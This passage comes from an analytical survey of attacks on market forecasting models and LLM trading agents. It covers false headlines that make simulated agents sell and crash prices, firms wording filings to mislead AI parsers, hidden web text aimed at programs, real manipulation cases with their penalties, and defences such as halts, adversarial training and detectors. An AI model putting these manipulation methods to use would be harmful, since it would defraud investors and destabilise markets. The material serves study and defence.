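| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **−$309** |

False good news left the victim with more money on five of the six stocks, although the average gain falls to $590 if Micron is excluded. It also made the account riskier, increasing its largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. To cause a loss deliberately, an attacker would have needed to know which way each share would move, and anyone who knows that can trade on it without attacking the model.

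This backtest fills every order at a recorded price, so it can't measure what an attacker would earn. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate those earnings with Kyle's $\lambda$, using $10^{-7}$ for a thinly traded share. If that value is the fractional price change per dollar traded, buying $16,000 of shares raises the price by 0.16%. The agent pays half of that increase on average, or about $13, which is within their estimate of $5 to $20 per attack.

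An attacker who already held $16,000 of the same share would gain about $26, but a spread of 0.2% would cost $32. With ten fooled agents, the gain rises to about $256. With a hundred, the formula implies a price rise of 16%, too large for a linear approximation to be credible. For a large company, $\lambda$ might be a thousand times smaller, so it would take a thousand agents to move the price by 0.16%. Thinly traded shares therefore offer more profit per fooled agent, but fewer agents are likely to be trading them at any moment.

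Wang and Saxena put the profit from trading ahead of $N$ agents at about $10 per agent, but this is really an estimate of the agents' extra trading costs. The attacker's gain depends on the attacker's own position. The attacker in their threat model has neither capital nor a brokerage account, and so could direct other people's trades but not profit from them.

### Who might attack

Attackers differ in how they would benefit and in what might stop them.

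| Attacker | How the attacker gains | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term trader | Sells to fooled models after their orders raise the price | Has to predict the size and timing of those orders |
| Short seller | Buys shares back cheaply after a fall | Needs victims who own the shares or will sell short |
| Rival firm | Takes the other side of bad trades or wins the victim's clients | Shares the gain with everyone else in the market |
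| Dishonest broker | Earns fees on extra trades or trades against its customers | Customers can compare its prices with another source |
| Saboteur | Wants the damage itself | Has to gain access and avoid being traced |
| Listed company | Raises its share price or finances itself more cheaply | Is liable for misleading statements |

The broker comes closest to profiting directly from the victim's loss. If it takes the other side of a customer's trade and keeps that position, it gains each dollar the customer loses on the trade. The profit formula is of little use for predicting whether a saboteur will attack, because a saboteur expects no trading gain and so won't be deterred by a small one.

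A single program could also write the misleading text and trade on it. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies this kind of attacker, using small Llama language models to write text and a separate model to score its sentiment.

### Companies that write for machines

Investors' programs download listed companies' reports, so a company can reach those programs without breaking into anything. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, tested whether companies adapt their reports to such programs. The researchers identified internet addresses that download filings in batches, and scored how easily software can process each filing. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, machine readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with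 machine readability.

The evidence on tone comes closer to manipulation than clear formatting, which deceives nobody. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that count as negative in financial writing, and many trading programs began using them. Companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid those words only after publication. Their use of words from an older, general-purpose list of negative terms did not change in the same way, as it should have if they simply had better news to report. Their managers also spoke in more positive and excited tones on conference calls.

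*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, adds the arrival of the language model BERT in 2018 as a second test. The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance, which have a larger $G$ in the profit formula, and in those that faced less risk of being sued, which have a smaller $\rho P$. The study does not show that any fund made a worse trade because of the wording.

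More recent evidence is weaker. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 management reports from 20 large US companies. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high both for writing aimed at machines and for signs of a manipulated tone. The two models mostly agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that either can recognise manipulation.

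Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models will miss unwelcome information, but does not name them. The article also describes a University of Chicago class in which students try to get a more favourable reading from a model by moving sections of a filing without rewriting them. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document.

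*More Than Human*, a study of AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, offers some evidence against the suspicion. It found that this language was more positive but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it. However, the study is about text written by AI, and a manager can write for machine readers without using AI.

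### Programs that exploit trend followers

An attacker can fool some victims with real trades. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes research at the Wharton School in which simulated speculators learn by trial and error. They receive information about an asset's value, and the more advanced ones also plan ahead by predicting how a trade will affect later conditions. When the value rises, these speculators buy more than the news justifies. Trend followers respond to the rising price by buying too, and the speculators sell to them before the price returns to the asset's value.

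Such a scheme should be hard to sustain for two reasons, according to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once a large bubble exists, following the plan is no longer in each speculator's interest. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator that departs from the plan. The simulated speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by using rules that depend on price thresholds. They settled on these destabilising strategies when trend following was strong.

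A trend follower is in effect a simple forecasting model, and the speculators change its input by moving the price. But they don't search for a small perturbation, and their profit comes partly from starting with better information than their victims.

Goldstein argues that the results of these experiments should carry over to real markets better than those of experiments on people, because a program is not aware of being in a simulation. The argument holds only if the simulated market resembles a real one. The researchers included trend followers for the speculators to exploit, and Goldstein acknowledges that no available market data show which traders use which algorithms.

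### False reports that moved prices

In August 2000, a former employee of a press-release service sent out the false announcement that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that regulators were investigating the company. He had sold Emulex shares short and made about $240,000, roughly 0.01% of the $2.2 billion fall in the company's market value. A court later sentenced him to 44 months in prison. News services repeated the release and investors sold, but nobody knows how much of the selling came from algorithms. The tests of current language models on this release, described earlier, can't show this.

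On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion within three minutes. Prices recovered soon after the agency denied the report. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility, and there is no public evidence that it traded on the fall. The speed of the fall suggests that algorithms did much of the selling, but some may have been reacting to falling prices rather than to the tweet. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many algorithms read the tweet.

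On 7 April 2025, social media accounts and then news organisations reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. The report may have begun as a misunderstanding of a television interview, and no one has shown that whoever started it profited. People believed it, since journalists repeated it on air, but how much of the buying was done by algorithms is unknown. Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, and the index closed above the peak of the false rally, so a fund that bought on the false report and kept its position would have made money.

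The Sichuan case of August 2026 provides the clearest figures for the profit formula. *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that an investor used AI to write 17 articles in November 2023 about a producer of soda ash, an industrial chemical. Four claimed that a boiler failure had stopped production, and 13 claimed that an earthquake had damaged the factory. Within about a day, the first group had 2,061 views and the second had 6,733. The investor traded soda ash futures during the same period and made 85,000 yuan after fees. The regulator confiscated this gain and fined the investor a further 400,000 yuan.

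If someone could count on the same gain and faced the same penalty, the break-even chance of being caught would be

$$\rho=\frac{85{,}000}{85{,}000+400{,}000}\approx 17.5\% .$$

If the chance were any lower, the scheme would make money on average. The true figure for this case may be lower than 17.5%, because the regulator counted all the trading gains made while the rumours were circulating. The investor argued that the profit did not come from the false articles, but the regulator rejected this without having to show that the articles had moved the price. Some people who read the articles questioned the company or complained to the authorities, but there is no evidence that any algorithm read them.

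In May 2026, the Beijing regulator fined two people 200,000 and 250,000 yuan for spreading a false story about chip orders. They had gained about 120 and 174 yuan, respectively. By the same calculation, either scheme would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught were above 0.07%. Large fines can deter people who expect small gains, but they matter less to someone who could make millions.

None of these cases involved an optimised attack, and there is no publicly documented case of one against a deployed forecasting model. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a fund may mistake an attack for a run of bad forecasts, and has good reason to keep quiet if it does find out.

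### Two traders and a predictable robot

The best-documented deception of a trading algorithm took place in Norway. A judgment of the country's supreme court, *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), describes how two day traders, working independently, found a weakness in a market-making program run by the broker Timber Hill. The program moved its buying and selling prices after each trade, no matter how few shares had changed hands. The traders could therefore raise its prices with several small purchases, then sell everything back to it at a profit.

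This would not have worked under Kyle's linear rule, because the sale would have lowered the price as much as the purchases had raised it. The program's fault was similar to the assumption behind Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation, where many small trades also moved the price much further than one large trade.

Between November 2007 and March 2008, one trader did this 42 times and made 243,000 kroner before fees. The other did it 30 times and made 156,442. Each averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner a time, though they sometimes lost money. The shares were thinly traded, so few other people were likely to interrupt the pattern.

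This was a black-box attack, and the traders had to trade with the program to query it. One of them told a newspaper, as quoted by Information Age, that the program's behaviour became clear after "acting against it a few times". Neither trader needed gradients or a surrogate model. But the program was a market maker with a crude pricing rule, so the case is little evidence of how easily someone could fool a more complex forecaster.

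### What the law prohibits

US law explicitly bans spoofing in futures markets. In share markets, authorities rely on broader bans on manipulation and fraud, which also cover false statements about a company. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits the spreading of false information by anyone who knew, or should have known, that it was false.

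China's Securities Law treats placing and cancelling large or frequent orders as manipulation if the trader never meant to trade. For futures, according to 金融界, Article 16 of the Futures and Derivatives Law forbids fabricating or spreading false information that disrupts the market, and Article 127 sets the penalties. In the Beijing case, one of the accused asked for leniency because AI had written the text, and the regulator refused.

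Someone who fools only a machine can generally still be held liable. In 2017, a US appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction under the futures spoofing ban, against a trader whose victims included firms that traded by algorithm. The offence depends on the trader's intent to cancel the order, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program reads it.

The Norwegian case shows that the answer can be less clear when the trades are real. A lower court convicted the two traders in 2010, and an appeal court acquitted them. The leading opinion in the supreme court found that their trades fit the legal wording on misleading signals, partly because others in the market could have mistaken the trades for real interest in the shares. But it also held that some conduct within that wording is lawful, and the prosecution lost its appeal. According to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders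 in algo cracking case*, the judges split three to two, and the court decided that the men had acted in full transparency. The law then in force implemented an older EU directive, so the judgment is a limited guide to current EU law.

An attack that people can't see would raise a harder legal problem. If a web page shows readers a true headline but gives a program hidden text about losses, no person receives a false statement. A US prosecutor could still argue that the hidden text was part of a scheme to defraud the program's owner. If the attacker had broken into the publisher's website or a price feed, laws against computer intrusion would also apply.

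Liability is also uncertain when the manipulator is a program. Goldstein says regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, and his simulated speculators produce no evidence of either. Rules based on a trade's effect may be easier to apply. According to Norway's Supreme Court, the rules applied in the Norwegian case focused on effect because lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove.

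## What happens when many models are fooled at once

A trading agent that buys or sells $16,000 of shares because of a false headline hardly moves most prices. If hundreds of agents read the headline and sell the same share within a few minutes, their orders can cause a crash. Programs that never read the headline may then sell because the price is falling.

### From one false input to a falling price

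For a false item to move prices by fooling many models, it first has to reach them, which is easy if they use the same news service or price feed. The models then have to make similar mistakes. They may do so because they use the same language model or calculate the same features, like the three price forecasters that one perturbation fooled. Their orders also have to arrive before other traders take the other side. The damage is greatest in a thin market, where few shares are waiting in the order book and each order moves the price further.

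More agents do not help if their mistakes are shared, as Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show with a standard formula. If each of $N$ agents makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. Suppose each of 100 agents typically buys or sells 100 shares too many. If their errors are independent, the combined error is typically about 1,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 7,100.

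### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling rate depended on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many buyers withdrew as prices became more volatile. US share prices fell about 9%. They began to recover after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and regained most of the loss within the hour.

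The crash shows how automated selling can trigger more automated selling, even if each program works as designed. It was not an adversarial-example attack. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with spoofing that they said had contributed to the crash, but there is no evidence that anyone computed a perturbation to fool a forecasting model.

### How three language models traded one position

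In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested whether trading agents could cause or worsen such a crash. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would manage a holding of 300 shares. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. The descriptions covered three stocks, nine price changes over the last five minutes (from −6% to +6%), and a position the agent had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

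| Model | Sold after the false report | Behaviour without the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if already at a loss |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Bought in up to 67% of cases after a fall if it had just bought, but sold in up to 33% if at a loss |

A model that sells on news can start a crash, while one that sells on falling prices can deepen a crash that began elsewhere.

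### A simulated market with up to 800 agents

Wang and Saxena then let agents with these habits trade a single share for one simulated hour. The share is always worth $100. "Value traders" know this and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is too low. In simplified form, the price in each second is

$$P_t=P_{t-1}+\lambda_t\big[\,80\,(100-P_{t-1})+D_t\,\big]+0.01\,\xi_t ,$$

where $D_t$ is the number of shares that everyone else buys, with sales counted as negative, and the last term is random noise. The price impact $\lambda_t$ starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold when prices are volatile, to imitate the loss of liquidity in 2010.

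If others sell $s$ shares a second, the price settles about $s/80$ dollars below 100, where the value traders buy shares at the same rate. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore lower the price by $2.50. That is a 2.5% fall, close to the 2.6% in the simulation.

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for one of the three models, and when it sells, it sells every share it holds. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. They separately tested a false headline and a sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2% when no agents are trading. The table gives the results for agents that behave like DeepSeek.

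| Agents | Runs in which the false headline caused a flash crash | Average fall after the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

The results for the headline were similar for all three models, and the market crashed in every run with 300 or more agents. With 400 agents, the price fell by 9.6% on average. The formula above accounts for only about 5.8 percentage points of that fall, because about 112,000 shares sold over four minutes amount to 467 a second. The rest probably comes from sales bunching together. One agent's sale moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market but by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, so several sales close together can push the price well below where it would settle. When the researchers kept the price impact constant, 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run.

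The large sale involved no attacker. DeepSeek agents deepened the fall because they sold once they were losing money. Gemini agents deepened it much less, to 10.8% with 400 agents. Luna agents had no effect because they do not trade on price changes alone.

These policies rest on nine answers for each market state. Wang and Saxena resampled the answers to see how much the results depend on which answers were drawn. The fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples, so that finding is fairly stable. But in a test with a smaller sale, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents caused a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

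The researchers also checked whether using measured probabilities in place of a live model distorted the results. When Luna made each agent's decisions in the ten minutes after the headline, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

US exchanges pause trading in a large company's stock if its price moves too far too quickly. In the simulation, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

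The pause never started in the 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the lower limit moved down too. The value traders probably also lifted the price off the limit before 15 seconds had passed. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%.

The large sale did trigger pauses, about two per run, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

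### Halting the agents directly

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that work without waiting for a language model. An immediate halt freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast within a minute. A hard loss limit caps an agent's holding at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

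| Control | False headline | Large sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Immediate halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Halt and limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The halt works after a false headline because the first few sales trigger it before most agents have traded. The loss limit is slower because an agent can sell on the news before it has lost anything, and 6% of headline runs still crashed when it was the only control. After the large sale, either control keeps the agents from selling near the bottom.

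A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading rather than sell its shares. With a stop-loss order instead, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold.

Halts also interrupt ordinary trading. In a calm hour, trading halted an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because the Gemini agents' own trades moved the price more.

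To test whether a halt traps investors in a falling share when the bad news is true, the researchers lowered the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The test favors the halt because the simulated value traders know the new value. In a real market, it may be hours before anyone knows it, and the price could keep falling while the agents wait.

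### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming that all agents are identical and sell everything at once gives the worst case, so Wang and Saxena relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The table shows the share of headline runs that crashed.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, from day trader to long-term saver | 4% | 100% |
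| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Most of these changes raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but don't prevent one. Different decision intervals help most, because they spread the sales over a longer time, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Real agents are unlikely to all make decisions on the same schedule, so this may be the most realistic version of the test. Agents that react to a news alert as soon as it arrives would place their orders closer together again.

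Mixing investor types also made the crash worse. Luna agents normally ignore price changes, but the versions told to follow trends sold when prices fell. After the large sale, a group of 400 Luna agents that included these versions deepened the crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

The response of other traders is harder to judge. The value traders never believe the headline and never run out of money, which makes the simulated market safer than one in which people also panic. But their buying grows only in proportion to the fall in price, while a sudden bargain in a real market may attract many new buyers.

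The simulated share is also thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The 300 agents that always crashed it together hold $9 million. In a market ten times as deep, causing a crash took about 3,000 agents with a total of $90 million, all holding the same share and reading the same story. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough for a market five times as deep, would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those accounts can choose among thousands of shares, and many may not trade on news. A crash in one small company's share is therefore much more plausible than one across the whole market.

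### How closely language models agree

Outside such simulations, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a language model make the same mistakes. They converted the correlation of errors into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho} .$$

Ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.70, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed $1/\rho$, here 1.43. Across four model families, the correlation was 0.40, so ten such forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

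Part of the similarity comes from training models on the answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. In a separate test, assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44.

Each question had one true and one false answer and came from a test of common misconceptions, so errors may look more alike than they would for share prices. The questions also don't measure how many models the same false headline would fool. Models that usually make different mistakes could still all be fooled by it, as the three in Wang and Saxena's test mostly were.

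In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 mostly technology stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models together equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters.

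That figure overstates how alike the models are. It leaves out every case in which one of them recommended holding, and models that all recommend buying are right or wrong together. Their trading also differed, as DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls and Claude in 1.8%.

### Who might absorb the shock

In Zhang's data, the models shared a tendency to buy, even after the market had fallen over the previous month. Agents with this tendency would cushion a fall instead of deepening it, although DeepSeek sold during five-minute falls, which are very different from falls over a month.

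Language models may also trade more steadily than people when their information is good. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that the models priced an asset near its fundamental value and formed only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than those of human traders. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

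False information reversed that benefit. Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25% to 30%. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This is an extreme test, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, and the market had no informed traders to correct the price.

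The same study found that more capable models made more similar trades, after allowing for their response to the gap between price and value. This finding is based on 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. If it holds, replacing older models with more capable ones could make agents' mistakes more correlated, even as each agent makes fewer of them.

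Differences between models can still protect a market. When Wang and Saxena replayed the false 2013 tweet about the White House, Luna held its shares in nearly every case and usually asked for confirmation. A market of Luna agents therefore did not react, while 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it in every run. Gemini's response depended on whether it recognised the old hoax, and it could not recognise a new one in this way. It sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the researchers changed the name to "the President".

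### Official warnings in 2026

Officials have treated correlated AI trading as a future risk more than a present one. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. Firms had held back partly because they considered such systems too unpredictable. The committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. It also noted that agents may benefit individual firms while making the market as a whole more prone to sharp moves.

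Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In a letter to the committee, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs.

In the United States, the House Democrats' questions about correlated AI trading also covered "herding behavior", according to Wang and Saxena. The lawmakers asked the securities regulator for answers by 31 July.

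In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She also asked whether markets might need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, in case faulty models caused a market meltdown. Wang and Saxena cite the speech as a warning that agents could trigger such a meltdown, which is a firmer claim than Breeden made.

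The Bank is studying the question with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The BIS plans to compare these models with simple rule-based agents, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and test ways to change it. Breeden's suggested safeguards would limit or stop trading across the whole market. The halts that worked in Wang and Saxena's simulation, however, stopped only the agents and let the value traders keep buying.

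## Training forecasters to resist attack and detecting altered inputs

A fund can't stop a spoofer's orders or an altered price from reaching its forecasting models, but it can train the models to react less to such inputs or try to detect and discard them. Both defences come from image classification, and their drawbacks are harder to tolerate in a market.

### Training on the worst allowed input

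Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that give a low loss on recorded inputs. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst perturbed version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}\;J(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains the perturbations that the model should withstand. The inner maximum is the untargeted attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the usual training problem. One training step works as follows:

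1. The program takes a batch of inputs with their correct labels.
2. It keeps the parameters fixed and perturbs each input by one or more gradient steps that raise the loss, staying within $\mathcal S$.
3. It calculates the loss on the perturbed inputs, still with the correct labels.
4. It moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch needs new perturbations, because the parameters have changed.

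The linear forecaster in the first section had weights 2, 1 and −3, and an attacker who changed each input by 0.02 lowered its score from 0.09 to −0.03. Suppose the correct label is "up" and the loss is 1 minus the score. A training step of size 1 then adds the altered inputs (0.08, −0.07 and 0.04) to the weights, which become 2.08, 0.93 and −2.96. The score under attack rises to about −0.017, and two more steps make it positive.

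### Which perturbations to allow

Training may give no protection against an attack that the set of allowed changes $\mathcal S$ leaves out, and the model may lose accuracy needlessly if $\mathcal S$ includes changes that nobody could make. Image researchers usually let every input value change independently by a small amount, which is a poor description of what attackers can do in markets. A trader can add shares to an order book but can't remove other people's orders, and someone who alters a price feed can't separately control each feature computed from the prices. The usual set also excludes a single large order far from the best price, even though such an order may cost almost nothing to place.

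*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* defines $\mathcal S$ by a detector's alarm threshold, and the attacker may make any change that stays below it. The defender sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. A state-space forecaster summarises the past in a list of internal numbers that it updates at every time step. The researchers trained one on clean data, computed attacks against it, and then continued training it on the attacked inputs paired with the correct future values. The table gives the mean absolute error before and after this extra training.

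| Data | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attack, before | Attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

After the extra training, the error under attack fell on all three datasets, but only partly because of greater resistance to the attack. On river flow, the attack added 1.4 to the error before the training and 2.8 after it, so the model had mainly become a better forecaster. On births, the attack had almost no effect before or after the training. A cruder attack that did not use the model, tested with a different detector, raised the original forecaster's error on births to 922, so the gradient attack used in training was probably far from the worst case. However, the crude attack used the true future values, which a market attacker would not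 have.

### Better accuracy is a different goal

Adversarial training can also improve a model that nobody is attacking. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, used it to improve an LSTM that predicts whether a share will rise or fall the next day. With ordinary training, the loss on past data fell steadily, but the loss on later data only fluctuated. They argue that a recorded price is one of many that random trading could have produced at that moment, so a model should give the same forecast for slightly different prices.

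Computing perturbations for every day of prices would be slow, so they perturb the list of numbers $e$ in the network's last internal layer:

$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\frac{\partial J}{\partial e}.$$

Training then minimises the loss on each original example plus a fraction of the loss on its perturbed version. The table gives the same network's accuracy under three kinds of training.

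| Training | 88 US stocks | 50 US stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| With random perturbations | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| With adversarial perturbations | 57.20% | 53.05% |

A gain of 2.3 points is substantial for a model that started 4.9 points above guessing. The gain of 1.1 points on the second dataset is less certain, because the ordinary network's accuracy varied by about 0.7 points between runs. Both datasets exclude days when a share hardly moved.

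None of this is evidence of security, because an attacker would change prices rather than $e$ itself, and the earlier layers could turn a small price change into a much larger change in $e$ than the training allowed for. Feng and colleagues tested robustness and found that, in relative terms, the ordinary network's accuracy fell about four times as much under attack as the adversarially trained network's. But their test used the same internal perturbations as the training. A network could do well on this test by making its internal values larger, so that a perturbation of fixed size matters less, and still be just as easy to fool with altered prices.

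### What resistance costs a trader

Nehemya and colleagues retrained their models to resist attack by adding their universal perturbation to part of the data and keeping the original labels. When 40% of the retraining data was perturbed, the targeted success rate fell from above 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%.

Retraining roughly halved both the effect of the attack and the models' advantage over guessing. The models forecast "up" for about half of the inputs without any attack. The attack added more than 40 percentage points to that share before retraining and about 20 afterward. The models' advantage over the 50% expected from guessing fell from almost 20 points to just under 10.

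An image classifier that drops from 95% to 85% accuracy may still be useful, but a trading model may become unprofitable after the same ten-point drop. Suppose each trade gains or loses 10 cents a share, before trading costs of 2.5 cents a share. A model that is right 70% of the time makes 1.5 cents a share on average. At 60%, it loses half a cent. For a model with a typical edge of a few points, an even smaller drop could erase the profit.

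The fund also bears this cost on days without an attack. If a more robust model earns $2,000 less per day but would save $50,000 on the day of an attack, it is worth using only if attacks occur more than once every 25 trading days on average.

Some of the loss is unavoidable if a useful signal is no larger than the perturbation. In the earlier example of a share falling by 1 cent a minute, an attacker reversed the slope by changing five prices by an average of 2.4 cents. A model that ignores such changes must also ignore real slopes of that size. By contrast, a dog in a photograph is still clearly a dog after every pixel has changed slightly.

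The experiment by Nehemya and colleagues is too narrow to establish their conclusion that making models more robust in this way is unsuitable for trading. They trained against one fixed perturbation instead of computing new ones as the model changed, so the model may have learned to recognise that pattern. An attacker who computed a new perturbation for the retrained model might succeed more than 70% of the time. But training against a smaller and more realistic set of changes might reduce accuracy less.

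### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector classifies each input as normal or altered without changing the forecasting model. Nehemya and colleagues built two, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network. The nearest-neighbour classifier compares a window of prices with the most similar windows in its training data and gives it the label most of them have. In both training and testing, 10% of the windows contained the perturbation.

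The nearest-neighbour detector failed to find the altered windows. The neural network found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be reliable, and both detectors got worse as the test weeks moved further from the training data. A change of 0.02% looks like an ordinary price movement, so recognising it requires working out what the price would otherwise have been, which is nearly the same problem as forecasting the price.

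This test should have been easy because the researchers gave the detectors the exact perturbation in advance, along with how often it would appear, and did not let the attacker change the perturbation. A real defender would have none of these advantages, so the detectors' failure is more informative than success would have been. However, the training set held only 120 windows, about 12 of them altered, and a detector trained on thousands might do better.

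In tests on electricity data, knowing the attack in advance made detection much more accurate. *Detect, Repair and Audit* measures detectors by their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best detector scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on three datasets, after training on the same two attacks it was tested on. The general anomaly detector supplied with TimeGPT, which was not trained on those attacks, never scored above 0.32.

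Half of the test inputs in those experiments were altered, which also makes a detector look better than it would in use. If a share $p$ of all inputs is altered, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the altered inputs and a share $f$ of the normal ones, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}.$$

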